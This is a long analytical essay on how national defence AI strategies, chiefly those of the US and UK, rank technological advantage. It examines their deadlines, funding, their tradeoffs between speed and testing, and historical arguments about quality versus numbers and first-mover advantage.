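# Technological advantage as a priority in national defence AI strategies

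## What is a defence AI strategy, and what does it mean by advantage?

A defence AI strategy is an official document that sets out why and how a country's armed forces will develop, buy and use artificial intelligence (AI). These documents vary in form. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is a long public policy paper with a vision, four objectives and a foreword by Ben Wallace, then the defence secretary. The strategy that the US Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026 is a six-page memorandum in which the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gives orders to his subordinates.

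Defence AI strategies define AI broadly. The British Ministry of Defence uses the term for a group of general-purpose technologies that could allow a machine to do work for which a person or an animal would need intelligence, particularly if the machine has taught itself the work from data. This definition covers both a simple statistical program that predicts when an engine will need repair and a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time.

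Since September 2025 the US Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War, a secondary title under an executive order (Federal Register, *Restoring the United States Department of War*, 2025). The legal name stays until Congress changes it. The House passed a bill to do so in July 2026 (AP, *House votes for Department of War renaming*, 2026), but Congress had not finished its annual defence bill as of 17 November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Since 29 September 2026 federal agencies have also had to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official texts. The order covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical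 system that surpasses human intelligence overall.

### How it differs from neighbouring documents

A defence AI strategy sits under a national security strategy, which covers every kind of threat and every means of meeting it, including diplomacy and trade. Britain's national security strategy was the Integrated Review of 2021, in which the government made excellence in AI central to its hope of becoming a "Science and Technology Superpower" by 2030. The defence ministry then worked out what that hope meant for soldiers, sailors and procurement staff.

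A civilian AI strategy deals with the economy and public life. Britain's National AI Strategy, also from 2021, was largely about growth and transforming whole industries, and Wallace presents his own document as a key element of it. Hegseth's American memorandum similarly starts from a broader document, a presidential order whose stated purposes are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, but it covers only national security.

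A strategy is harder to distinguish from a binding directive. A superior uses a directive to tell officials what they must do, and a strategy to set their aims while leaving much of the method to them. The British text is mostly a strategy in this sense, since the ministry asks every part of defence to "identify those elements relevant to them and act accordingly". Hegseth's memorandum is titled a strategy but is largely a directive, with the words "I direct" occurring more than a dozen times.

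Even so, his orders bind only his own department, and only within the law. The monthly "Barrier Removal Board" he sets up can waive only requirements that do not come from statute. US defence programme managers have to satisfy both his memorandum and the binding provisions of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law in which Congress sets defence policy. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a guide for these managers, therefore sets the two side by side.

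### Who writes one, for whom, and what follows

The minister or the minister's staff usually write the strategy, and its first readers are the people who must carry it out. Hegseth addresses his to senior Pentagon leaders, the commanders who run operations around the world, and the heads of defence agencies. The British ministry wants all its senior leaders to read its strategy, but two of the four objectives concern the AI industry and other governments. A public strategy is therefore partly an advertisement to firms and a signal to allies and rivals. It may also be incomplete, as Hegseth's is, because some initiatives are in classified annexes.

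The British Ministry of Defence says that AI in defence has no single overall owner. It divides the work between a policy unit and a Defence AI Centre, which handles research and technical questions. In the United States, much of the work falls to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Department of War renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. The office's programmes and contracts continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

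The January memorandum also gave each service chief and operational commander 30 days to name a lead for AI integration, and each part of the department 60 days to submit a plan for hiring AI specialists. An official who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal.

Subordinate commands also write their own strategies. Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and supplies the US Air Force's equipment, published one in November 2026 with an implementation plan. ExecutiveGov describes four phases, the first of which is about six months spent listing the command's data, its uses of AI and its workforce's skills. The command must meet the criteria for each phase before it starts the next. Its staff must also follow the department's 2021 guidance on responsible AI, which is defence ministries' term for their principles and procedures for lawful, reliable and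 accountable military AI. "The goal is not to use SI everywhere," said Demica Reeves, the command's data and super intelligence officer, in a tone very different from Hegseth's.

A strategy does not itself provide money. Ministers can move funds they already hold, and Hegseth points to several of these, but they have to ask the legislature for any large sum.

### What armed forces use AI for

The best-known use of AI in defence is intelligence analysis, where it helps find what matters in more images, signals and reports than people can review. According to the US Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the American Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and detects objects in real time. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* also describes it as a targeting platform.

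Decision-support software goes a step further by helping to work out what to do. In May 2021 British soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried a program that processed information on terrain and surroundings to help them plan. The ministry reports that it saved significant time compared with the human team, with plans of equal or higher quality, but its account contains no figures. Targeting is the most consequential use of decision support. Agent Network, one of Hegseth's projects, is to develop AI for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

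Autonomous vehicles are machines that carry out some or all of a task without a human at the controls. The British ministry gives the example of Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, a 25-ton uncrewed combat jet that began flight tests in 2019. Russia says the jet has some level of artificial intelligence. The ministry distinguishes five degrees of autonomy, from a machine that a person operates throughout to one that makes independent decisions within goals that people have set.

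In cyber operations, forces attack or defend computer networks. Wallace's foreword asks readers to imagine military networks that use AI to identify threats and defend against them. In logistics, the US Air Force has an AI-enabled tool for planning munitions from the firm Virtualitics, and ExecutiveGov reports that the Air Force has extended the contract to all its major commands. For office work, Hegseth wants to use GenAI.mil to give the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.

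A general order to use more AI sooner applies to both writing office memos and targeting, even though a mistake in a memo may waste an afternoon and a mistake in targeting can kill the wrong people.

Governments class AI, along with technologies such as quantum computing, as an emerging and disruptive technology, meaning a new technology that they expect to change how wars are fought. That expectation may turn out wrong for any one of them. AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Private firms make much of the progress, as both documents acknowledge, and Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release.

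If rivals can buy or copy much the same dual-use models, an army gains little advantage from a good model alone. Its advantage then depends less on inventing a technology than on adopting it, which means bringing it into regular use by forces trained and organised for it.

### Keeping up, holding an edge, and dominance

The word "advantage" covers at least three aims in these texts, and authors slide from one to another without notice.

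A state that aims to keep up wants to ensure that no rival gains a lead big enough to hurt it. Britain's defence ministry expresses this aim when it warns that the country must adapt or "increasingly fall behind our allies and competitors". Several states can keep up at the same time, so one can succeed without another failing.

Holding an edge means being ahead, at least in some fields. Wallace writes of maintaining strategic advantage through cutting-edge technology, which is a claim to be ahead. Two rivals cannot both lead in the same field, though each may lead in a different one. A smaller power can also limit the claim, as the British ministry does in its vision of being the most effective defence organisation in AI "for our size".

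Dominance is a lead so large that no rival can seriously contest it, so only one state can have it. Hegseth uses the word from the opening heading to the closing line. He also uses "lead", "advantage" and "overmatch" as if they all meant the same thing. He never defines dominance or says at what level the United States would have reached it. He orders measurements of deployment speed, rates of use and effect on missions. These would show whether the department is moving quickly, but none compares American forces with Chinese or Russian ones.

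A government that wants to keep up with its rivals can slow down once it has caught up and take the time to check its systems, but one that wants dominance has no obvious place to stop, because any gain by a rival shrinks its lead.

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if no state wants a war. The British defence ministry writes that adversaries are investing heavily to challenge "our technological edge", and an official in Moscow could see the British plans for military AI as the same kind of threat.

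If states keep responding to each other, the result may be an arms race, in which rivals increase their military power quickly because of each other. Hegseth writes of an "AI arms race", but his use of the phrase does not establish that there is one. That would require evidence that each side speeds up in response to the other. An air force that buys software to plan its munitions may simply want to save staff time, and would have bought it even without a rival.

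### Strategic advantage and decision advantage

Decision advantage is the ability to understand a situation and act on it faster or better than an opponent. It is the most direct benefit AI could bring a commander. The British Ministry of Defence lists it as one of four outcomes it wants from AI, alongside efficiency, new capabilities and a better-equipped workforce. The US Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave it as the purpose of its work.

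Strategic advantage is a lasting edge over rivals that changes what a state can achieve or prevent, as distinct from success in one battle. For example, a state has it if a neighbour gives up a plan to invade because the invasion would fail.

Decision advantage does not necessarily win campaigns or deter rivals. In theory, better software lets a headquarters plan faster, faster planning wins engagements, enough of those win a campaign, and a rival who expects to lose the campaign never starts it. Each step can fail. The brigade in the 2021 trial planned faster than a human team on an exercise, but an enemy who bought a similar program a year later would have cancelled the gain. Quick decisions are also of little use to a force that has run out of shells, and speed does not make up for a wrong decision. Evidence that a tool speeds up decisions is therefore evidence of decision advantage only,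 and only if the decisions are at least as good as before.

### How to tell that a goal ranks highly

Nearly every strategy contains a long list of goals described as vital. Three signs help a reader tell which come first: where a goal appears in the text, what money and deadlines are attached to it, and whether it takes priority when it conflicts with another goal.

The position of a statement about advantage is the weakest sign of its priority, because a government can display a sentence prominently without committing to anything. Position still shows what the writers want readers to remember. Hegseth puts "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" directly under the subject line, and Wallace mentions strategic advantage in the third paragraph of his foreword, alongside research, development and experimentation.

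Funding and deadlines are better evidence of a strategy's priorities than its stated aims, because someone has to find the money and report on whether the deadline was met. Hegseth ties funding to AI use unusually directly, since exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems face a funding review.

A budget request is good evidence of what a government wants, but the legislature may not grant it. The Trump administration's defence request for fiscal 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Both sums are part of a $350 billion package that needs a separate vote, a plan that the House Appropriations Committee called "risky and uncoordinated". In mid-November, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers, Legal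 500 judged the future of the whole defence budget uncertain.

The most telling sign of how highly a government ranks advantage is what it is willing to give up for it. Speed often conflicts with test and evaluation, the trials and analysis that establish whether a system works, and how it fails, before and after forces field it. (Experimentation, which both documents also call for, is looser, with troops trying a tool to see what it might be good for.) Testing takes time, and a government that fears a rival feels it has little time to spare.

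Hegseth says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not explain "alignment", which in AI research usually means that a system does what the people responsible for it intend. Wallace wants Britain to pursue advantage ambitiously "while upholding the standards, values and norms" of its society, but does not say which would take priority if they conflicted.

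Few ministers will want to put Hegseth's sentence in a public document. Where it is missing, the next best place to look is the rules on exceptions, which set out which officials may skip a test, whose signature they need, and whether anyone has to sign when a system arrives late.

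## How highly do different countries rank technological advantage?

Nearly every government that publishes its thinking on military AI mentions advantage, or the fear of losing it, in the opening pages. Fewer say how much they will spend on AI, and the sums look small next to what the same governments spend on warheads or submarines. The United States differs most in what it is willing to give up for advantage. In a January 2026 memorandum, Pete Hegseth ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. Britain's defence ministry also accepted more risk in its 2022 strategy, but did not call delay the greater danger.

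### What each government has published

The US defence department has issued three AI strategies. The first, dated 2018, is classified, but the department released a public summary in February 2019. The second, released in November 2023 by Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, replaced the first and also covered data and analytics. The third is Hegseth's memorandum. The headings broadly show how the language became stronger: "Harnessing AI to Advance Our Security and Prosperity" in 2018, "Accelerating Decision Advantage" in 2023, and "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" in 2026.

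Britain's 2022 AI strategy dates from Boris Johnson's government. Keir Starmer's government later asked a politician, a soldier and a foreign policy expert from outside the ministry to review all of defence. The government accepted all 62 recommendations in their report, the Ministry of Defence's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025*. Ministers set out the funding a year later in a Defence Investment Plan, presented on 30 June 2026. According to *DefTech and the DIP*, a briefing by the British technology trade association techUK, the plan also includes a commitment to produce a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" to link all the ministry's programmes. That document will presumably replace the 2022 strategy.

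NATO's members agreed an AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024. The alliance has published only summaries of both. Canada's defence department and armed forces issued a joint strategy in 2024, in English and French. Japan's defence ministry published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024, in Japanese. A task force of France's armed forces ministry reported in September 2019, and the ministry set up an AI agency (AMIAD) in 2024.

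China has no public defence AI strategy, so outsiders infer its aims from other documents. The State Council's AI development plan of July 2017 is mainly civilian, and most foreign readers rely on unofficial translations of it. The defence white paper of 2019 and Xi Jinping's report to the Communist Party congress of October 2022 have official English versions. Both describe "intelligent" warfare, the Chinese term for war fought with AI, as something the armed forces must prepare for, but neither is detailed enough to guide procurement.

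| Country or body | Document and date | Goal | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Public summary of the 2018 strategy, February 2019 | "Harnessing AI to Advance Our Security and Prosperity" | A joint AI centre to lead the work |
| United States | Data, analytics and AI strategy, November 2023 | "Accelerating Decision Advantage" | Five outcomes, from awareness of the battlefield to office work |
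| United States | Department of War memorandum, January 2026 | An "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components, from front to back" | Seven projects, deadlines in days and months, funds without sums |
| Britain | UK Ministry of Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Adopt and exploit AI at pace and scale for Defence advantage" | Named offices, dates for secure cloud computing |
| Britain | Ministry of Defence review, 2025 | "making the UK the leading edge of innovation in NATO" | £400 million for an innovation body, a protected share of the equipment budget |
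| NATO | AI strategy, October 2021, revised July 2024 | "accelerate and mainstream AI adoption in capability development and delivery" | Six principles of responsible use; members decide their own spending |
| France | Task force report, September 2019 | AI in the service of defence (translated title) | Since 2024, an agency with about €300 million a year |
| Canada | Defence AI strategy, 2024 | An AI-enabled force by 2030 (paraphrase) | Five lines of effort, including ethics, safety and trust |
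| Japan | Basic policy on AI, July 2024 | Adapt to new ways of fighting with fewer people (paraphrase) | Seven priority uses |
| China | Xi's congress report, October 2022 | "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" | Target dates for modernising the whole military; no public AI budget |

### Where the texts place advantage

Prominent sentences about technology can mislead readers about how highly a country ranks it, as in the British defence review of 2025. John Healey, then defence secretary, writes in the second paragraph of his foreword that whoever gets new technology to their forces quickest "will win", but he lists innovation fourth among his five ambitions, after leadership in NATO, readiness for war and economic growth. The three reviewers describe the nuclear deterrent as "the nation's top defence priority".

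Healey's evidence also does not establish his claim that the quickest adopter wins. He points out that drones now kill more people in Ukraine than traditional artillery does, which is a good reason to buy drones. But Russia and Ukraine have both adopted drones in huge numbers, and neither has won as a result.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 strategy makes more modest claims. It calls AI "one of our top priorities" and lists adoption "for Defence advantage" as the second of four objectives, after getting the organisation ready with trained staff and usable data. The ministry also concedes that the United States leads the world in AI and that China has become world class in many aspects of it, so it could hardly promise dominance.

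Japan's defence ministry wants AI partly because the forces struggle to recruit from a shrinking and ageing population, and AI may let fewer people do the same work. This reason has little to do with leading other countries, but the ministry also wants to keep up with rivals and new ways of fighting.

In Canada and NATO, much of the concern is about working with allies. NATO members want their AI systems to be compatible, and a smaller member that falls too far behind the United States may be unable to connect its forces to American networks. Such a country's first priority is therefore to keep up with its allies.

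China's texts rank technological advantage high. In his congress report, Xi lists uncrewed and intelligent combat capabilities among the things the forces must develop faster. But this takes up only half a sentence in a passage that also covers strategic deterrence, training and many other subjects, which is too little to establish a military doctrine.

### Money and deadlines

Hegseth sets deadlines for almost everything in his memorandum but gives hardly any funding figures. The memorandum centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", three for fighting, two for intelligence and two for office work. In Swarm Forge, elite military units work with technology firms to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up simulation. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about foreign technology into weapons "in hours not years". Each project has a single accountable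 leader who shows progress every month to the deputy secretary, the department's second-in-command. Each project had six months, until early July 2026, to have its first military users demonstrate the results.

Every service, operational command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the seven, and the Department of War's AI office was to rank them all "by speed and impact". The department relies for funding on existing programmes, the One Big Beautiful Bill (the 2025 tax and spending law) and a reserve of withheld funds that it can release quickly. The public text gives no amount for any of these, though Hegseth's classified annexes may.

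Britain has published many more figures, which allow a rough comparison. The Defence Investment Plan is based on a budget of £298 billion over four years, according to Shephard Media's *UK Defence Investment Plan*. Singsit (2026) reports in *UK unveils long-delayed defence plan with £5bn drone investment* that £5 billion of this goes to drones and autonomous systems. That is about 1.7 per cent of the total. Two projects specifically for AI get £100 million each. The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce will work in bursts of six to nine months on automated planning, drone swarms, combining intelligence, and operations where an enemy jams signals. Project Frontier prepares the ministry for much more powerful AI, beginning with tools to reduce its cyber risk. If the ministry spends the £200 million within the same four years, the two projects will take about 0.07 per cent of the budget.

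By comparison, the government has committed £15 billion to its nuclear warhead programme in this Parliament, 75 times as much. That ratio is a poor guide to ministers' priorities, because software costs far less than a warhead and a good deal of spending on AI sits under other headings. The plan puts £740 million into a Digital Targeting Web, meant to connect sensors to weapons, and brings spending on the ministry's basic digital network to £1.8 billion by 2030. The AI would have little data to work on without these networks, so some of this money is arguably spending on AI.

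Adding the British figures for 2025 and 2026 together would almost certainly count some money twice. In 2025 the government promised £5 billion for new technology, made up of more than £4 billion for autonomous systems and nearly £1 billion for lasers and similar weapons, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Major 5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*. The 2026 figure, also £5 billion, is for drones and autonomous systems alone.

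A better sign of British priorities is that the Strategic Defence Review reserved 10 per cent of the equipment budget for novel technologies. A member of the review team calls this the first time that a defence review has formally protected money for future needs (*I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review*, Chatham House, 2025). New technology is usually easy to cut when a ship runs over budget, because no shipyard depends on it yet. However, the reserve covers all novel technologies, so an official could meet the target without buying any AI.

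The ministry also published the investment plan more than half a year after its autumn 2025 target. The plan depends on over £10 billion of efficiency savings that the ministry has yet to make. Starmer said the new equipment would help deter threats, while critics told the Associated Press that defence needed far more money, according to South China Morning Post's *Self-flying jets, drones, no-crew subs* (2026).

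France gives its AI agency about €300 million a year. That is well under one per cent of the French defence budget, but over four years it comes to more than Britain's two named projects combined. NATO has no army to equip, and its members pay for their own AI. A group of them also finances a €1 billion venture fund for young technology firms. China has set military modernisation targets for 2027, 2035 and the middle of the century, but it does not publish its military AI spending, so any comparison with American spending rests on estimates.

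Who receives a project's progress reports can indicate its priority as well as its funding does, and costs less. The British taskforce reports directly to the chief of the defence staff, who heads the armed forces, and the American projects report directly to the deputy secretary. Monthly meetings with someone that senior can help a project leader solve stubborn problems, and they give the leader a strong reason to show progress each time.

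### What gives way

All three American strategies aim at some kind of advantage, but the 2026 strategy accepts more risk to gain it. The 2018 strategy made leadership in military ethics and AI safety one of five main lines of work. The 2023 strategy drew the department's needs as a pyramid, with good data at the bottom and responsible AI at the top. In the 2026 memorandum, Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and orders the AI office to bring all existing guidance into line with the memorandum.

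The British defence ministry said in 2022 that it did not have to choose between responsible AI and rapid adoption. It called responsible AI "the best way of ensuring fast-paced, effective and innovative AI adoption", arguing that staff and firms work faster when they trust the rules. That may well be true over several years, but it is less helpful to an officer whose system is ready months before its safety review will be finished.

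Elsewhere in the strategy, the ministry calls for both risk-taking and restraint. It wants a culture "prepared to tolerate increased risk", and it sees an immediate challenge in ensuring that ethical questions and related procedures do not impede legitimate development. But it also rejects a "race to the bottom" and leaves the existing safety regulators largely unchanged. It commits without exception to keeping Britain's nuclear weapons under politicians' control, whatever AI the strategic systems contain.

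Limits that a government keeps even when a rival refuses to follow are the clearest evidence that it ranks something above technological advantage. French ministers have ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons, and Japan has said it does not intend to develop them. Both limits still allow systems with a good deal of autonomy, so the two countries may give up little advantage, but the French military could not adopt a fully autonomous lethal weapon without a change in government policy.

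China's position is harder to judge. In a paper submitted to a United Nations meeting in December 2021, the Chinese government urged states, especially major powers, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI. This contrasts sharply with Hegseth's wording. But the paper is a diplomatic document aimed mainly at a stronger rival, and a country that is behind loses little by asking the leader to hold back. Without access to the Chinese military's internal rules, outsiders cannot tell whether it applies the same restraint to itself.

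In the Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (June 2026), Britain's most senior officer argued that AI would transform defence at least as much as the internet had. He admitted that he was perhaps "swayed by the AI doomsters" and half hoped that progress would reach its limits, but he still announced the new taskforce.

### What a count of technologies shows

The comparisons so far depend on choosing passages, and another reader might choose differently. Counting is one way around this. The CNTR Monitor's *A Global Perspective on New Military Technologies in National Security Strategies* (2024) counts the technologies in 19 national security strategies from 12 countries. It was produced by the Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR), a German research group of political scientists, natural scientists and engineers. The German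 foreign office funds the work, according to the German edition, CNTR's *Technologie und Rüstungskontrolle* (2024).

The texts are national security strategies, not defence AI strategies. The researchers began with a list of technologies they expected to find and added others they found in trial readings. They ended with 18 categories and 159 subcategories, then marked where each appeared. The "Computing" category, for instance, contains AI, cyber defence, cyber attack, data science and several more.

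All 12 countries mention computing, communication and improvements to conventional weapons and protection. All except Japan mention quantum technology, although hardly any military uses of it have gone beyond a demonstration. AI accounts for about 18 per cent of the computing entries, behind cyber defence at 21 per cent and just ahead of offensive cyber tools at 16 per cent. The researchers found that governments often mention AI but rarely explain what they would use it for.

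Countries vary widely in how many of the 18 categories they mention. South Korea mentions 17, Britain and Spain 15, the United States 14, Russia and Poland 13, France 11, Japan and the Netherlands 10, Pakistan 8, Belgium 7 and Germany 5. The NATO members do not share a common profile. The American profile resembles those of Britain, Spain and Russia, and is least like Germany's.

The researchers also compared the purposes technology serves in each country's texts, which differ more sharply. In the American strategies of 2017 and 2022, technology is mainly a means of staying ahead of China and Russia. French officials treat new technologies largely as dangers to guard against. They plan mainly to modernise aircraft, ships and ground forces, with cyber and space as the main new fields, and AI is a comparatively small part of their military goals. Pakistan's government wants to close the gap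 with India, while Russia emphasises technological independence.

Germany's 2023 strategy defines security to include energy, the supply of medicines and the climate, so it gives little space to technology. AI is among the leading priorities in that small part of the text, although the count of five categories could suggest that the government has no interest in it.

The British result is odder still, because nuclear forces come up most often in the strategies of 2021 and 2023, and digital technologies appear as concrete examples in only one place. Yet by 2023 the defence ministry had published a whole strategy on AI. The researchers note that Britain keeps such detail in separate documents. The counts are also a poor guide to later action, since France founded its military AI agency two years after the review in which AI played a small part.

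A mention may also reflect either a fear or a plan. Belgium's most frequent subcategory is offensive cyber tools, which its government describes both as a threat and as something it wants. The number of documents also matters, because more pages give a country more chances to mention something. The sample included three texts from the Netherlands, two each from Britain, Spain and the United States, and one from Germany. However, South Korea reached 17 categories with a single text.

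A government may also leave a technology out of its strategy because it takes it for granted. The American strategies have no entries under uncrewed systems and robots, even though American drones had flown combat missions for two decades. They do have entries under autonomous technology, which is a separate category. The researchers suggest that many governments no longer think of remotely piloted drones as new.

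China is missing from the sample because the team needed texts in English or another language it could code. This is a serious gap in a study of technological rivalry, because China is one of the two states the American strategies are meant to counter, and Japan's government also names it as a threat. The texts are also dated, since Britain, France and the United States all issued new national strategies in 2025. CNTR's next edition, PEASEC's *CNTR Monitor 2025* (2025), focuses on AI in global security and has a chapter on the "geopolitical innovation race".

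### From strategy to use

A strategy can rank technological advantage first and still change little in practice. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined nine AI strategies and plans from across the US defence department. It found that they did not fully describe the resources they would need or the risks they faced. These gaps make it hard to judge how highly a goal really ranks, because readers cannot tell which other programmes would lose money to AI or which risks the leadership has accepted.

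The public part of Hegseth's memorandum has much the same weakness. It names funds but gives no amounts and lists no risks. Its deadlines and named leaders are an improvement on a plan that assigns a task to nobody, since an auditor can at least check whether a demonstration took place.

*The Very Long Game* (2024), edited by Heiko Borchert, Torben Schütz and Joseph Verbovszky, is the widest survey of what happens after countries publish their defence AI strategies. Its 25 country case studies address the same questions: how the armed forces think about AI, how they develop, organise and fund it, what they have fielded, and how they train people to use it. The contributors found a gap between what governments declared and what their forces used. Differences between two countries' strategies may therefore be a poor guide to differences between their armed forces.

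Habit is one obstacle to adopting new technology. In his London speech, the chief of the defence staff recalled two army officers who told 350 people at staff college in 2003 that they preferred a paper notebook to a digital one because it would survive a bullet. He used the story to show how long a military can take to accept a technology that everyone around it already uses.

In 2021 the British defence ministry promised a single "Digital Backbone", a network to carry data to its AI systems, and the 2022 AI strategy depended on it. According to techUK, five years of setbacks and delays followed, partly because it was unclear what the programme was for and who had authority over its design. The 2026 investment plan gives the programme another £420 million.

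## Why do governments want a technological lead, and are their reasons sound?

Ministers who want a technological lead usually argue that better weapons can make up for smaller numbers, that faster decisions win battles, and that a rival may otherwise take the lead. For AI, they add that companies make most of the advances, so the armed forces that adopt them fastest will gain most. They also expect a lead to bring deterrence, prestige and jobs in peacetime. Research on past military innovations supports some of these arguments better than others. There are good reasons to learn to use a new technology well, but fewer to expect that having it first will give a lasting advantage.

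### Quality against numbers

American officials have tried three times to cancel out an opponent's numbers with better technology, which they call an "offset" strategy. In the 1950s Dwight Eisenhower's administration did not want to pay for an army as large as the Soviet Union's, so it relied on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet army. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had a comparable nuclear arsenal, and an American threat to answer a tank attack with nuclear weapons had become harder to believe. Harold Brown, defence secretary from 1977 to 1981, therefore backed precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and sensors that could find Soviet columns far behind the front. In late 2014 Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, announced a "Third Offset", which relied heavily on AI and autonomous machines to preserve the American edge over China and Russia.

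During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a formula that helps estimate how much better a smaller force's weapons must be to match a larger force. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, a force's strength is its quality (how quickly each aircraft destroys enemies) multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets. An air force with a third as many aircraft as its opponent therefore needs each one to be nine times as good to match it.

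Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), seven analysts at the American research organisation RAND, examined four contests that AI could change, including quantity against quality. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, they compared 300 autonomous jets that destroy nine opponents for every jet lost with 950 cheaper drones, and the drones won. The figures fit Lanchester's rule, which gives the jets a strength of 810,000 (9 × 300²) and the drones 902,500 (950²), with about 300 drones left at the end.

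This result assumes that every jet can shoot at every drone, and vice versa. If the jets could turn the battle into a series of duels, numbers would count only once, and the jets would destroy all 950 drones while losing about 106 of their own. A real battle would probably fall between these two cases, because short-range drones cannot all reach the fight at once and jets run out of missiles.

Better technology can make up for smaller numbers, but the lead may have to be very large. AI may not even favour the side with the best machines. The political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that networks of cheap robotic systems could "bring quantity back into the equation". *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an opportunity for the United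 States, whose forces could use masses of cheap uncrewed systems to deter or defeat a larger rival. This would reverse the earlier offsets, because technology would supply the numbers instead of making up for a lack of them.

An opponent can also make a better weapon less effective by changing how it fights. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that since 1918 well-trained armies have survived ever deadlier firepower by dispersing, digging in, using cover and combining infantry, artillery and tanks. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces with precision weapons and advanced sensors destroyed Iraqi units with very few losses of their own. Biddle gives much of the credit to Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, where many observers credited the technology. He argues that these mistakes made the technology far more deadly than it would have been against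 a skilled army. Study notes on his book *Military Power* use the argument to judge any new weapon by whether it makes cover and dispersion useless or only requires soldiers to get better at them.

Biddle argued in a 2023 essay for *Foreign Affairs* that new technology had not revolutionised the war in Ukraine. The spread of drones has since made hiding much harder, which challenges his argument. But the front has moved slowly, as he would expect when both armies disperse and dig in.

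### Faster decisions

John Boyd, an American air force colonel, argued from the 1970s that a pilot who observes, decides and acts faster than an opponent forces the opponent to respond to a situation that has already changed. Many of today's hopes for AI in headquarters come from this idea.

The Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914 is good evidence for part of the case for a technological lead. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023), a history of military electrification, describes how one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly. German commanders learned the Russian marching orders, and their troops captured 100,000 men. Yet even this extraordinary decision advantage won only a battle, and the war in the east lasted until 1918.

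The slower steps around a faster tool limit how much it helps. Suppose a strike takes ten hours from the first sighting of a target, with four hours for analysis, two for approval and four for moving an aircraft into range. Software that does the analysis eight times faster, in half an hour, cuts the total to six and a half hours, a reduction of only 35 per cent.

Commanders who decide quickly also depend on software to choose what they look at. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) expect decision superiority to come less from better sensors than from control over the information and options that commanders see. If an enemy corrupts that information, speed can become a weakness, because a fast headquarters will act on a false report sooner. Burdette and other RAND analysts (2026) recommend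 deception as one use of AI for American forces, but their opponents can use it too.

*Modern War Journal* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk". Speed helps most when delay is fatal and the choice is simple, as when a ship has seconds to shoot down a missile. It helps much less when a government is deciding whether to widen a war.

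### The fear that a rival gets there first

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". A year earlier, Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University had argued more carefully that an army which fell behind on AI might never catch up, because a war could come first. He thought an army could still catch up on vehicles by buying equipment, and on computer networks by working at them for long enough. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles on military AI, quotes Hu's argument.

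Hu's fear makes most sense if military AI is hard to copy. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that advanced weapons in general have become much harder to copy because their complexity has grown exponentially. Britain's *Dreadnought*, which made all other battleships obsolete, entered service in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship by 1909. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged that China was still struggling to match American jets.

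Stolen plans help less than they used to, according to the two brothers interviewed in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019). Much of the difficulty in using them is making thousands of parts work together. The brothers' article for War on the Rocks gives the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines, which they call a relatively small error rate. A jet needs millions of lines, and at that rate each million would contain 5,900 defects, any of which might matter in flight. If they are right, the advantage of moving first may be growing, as The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) points out.

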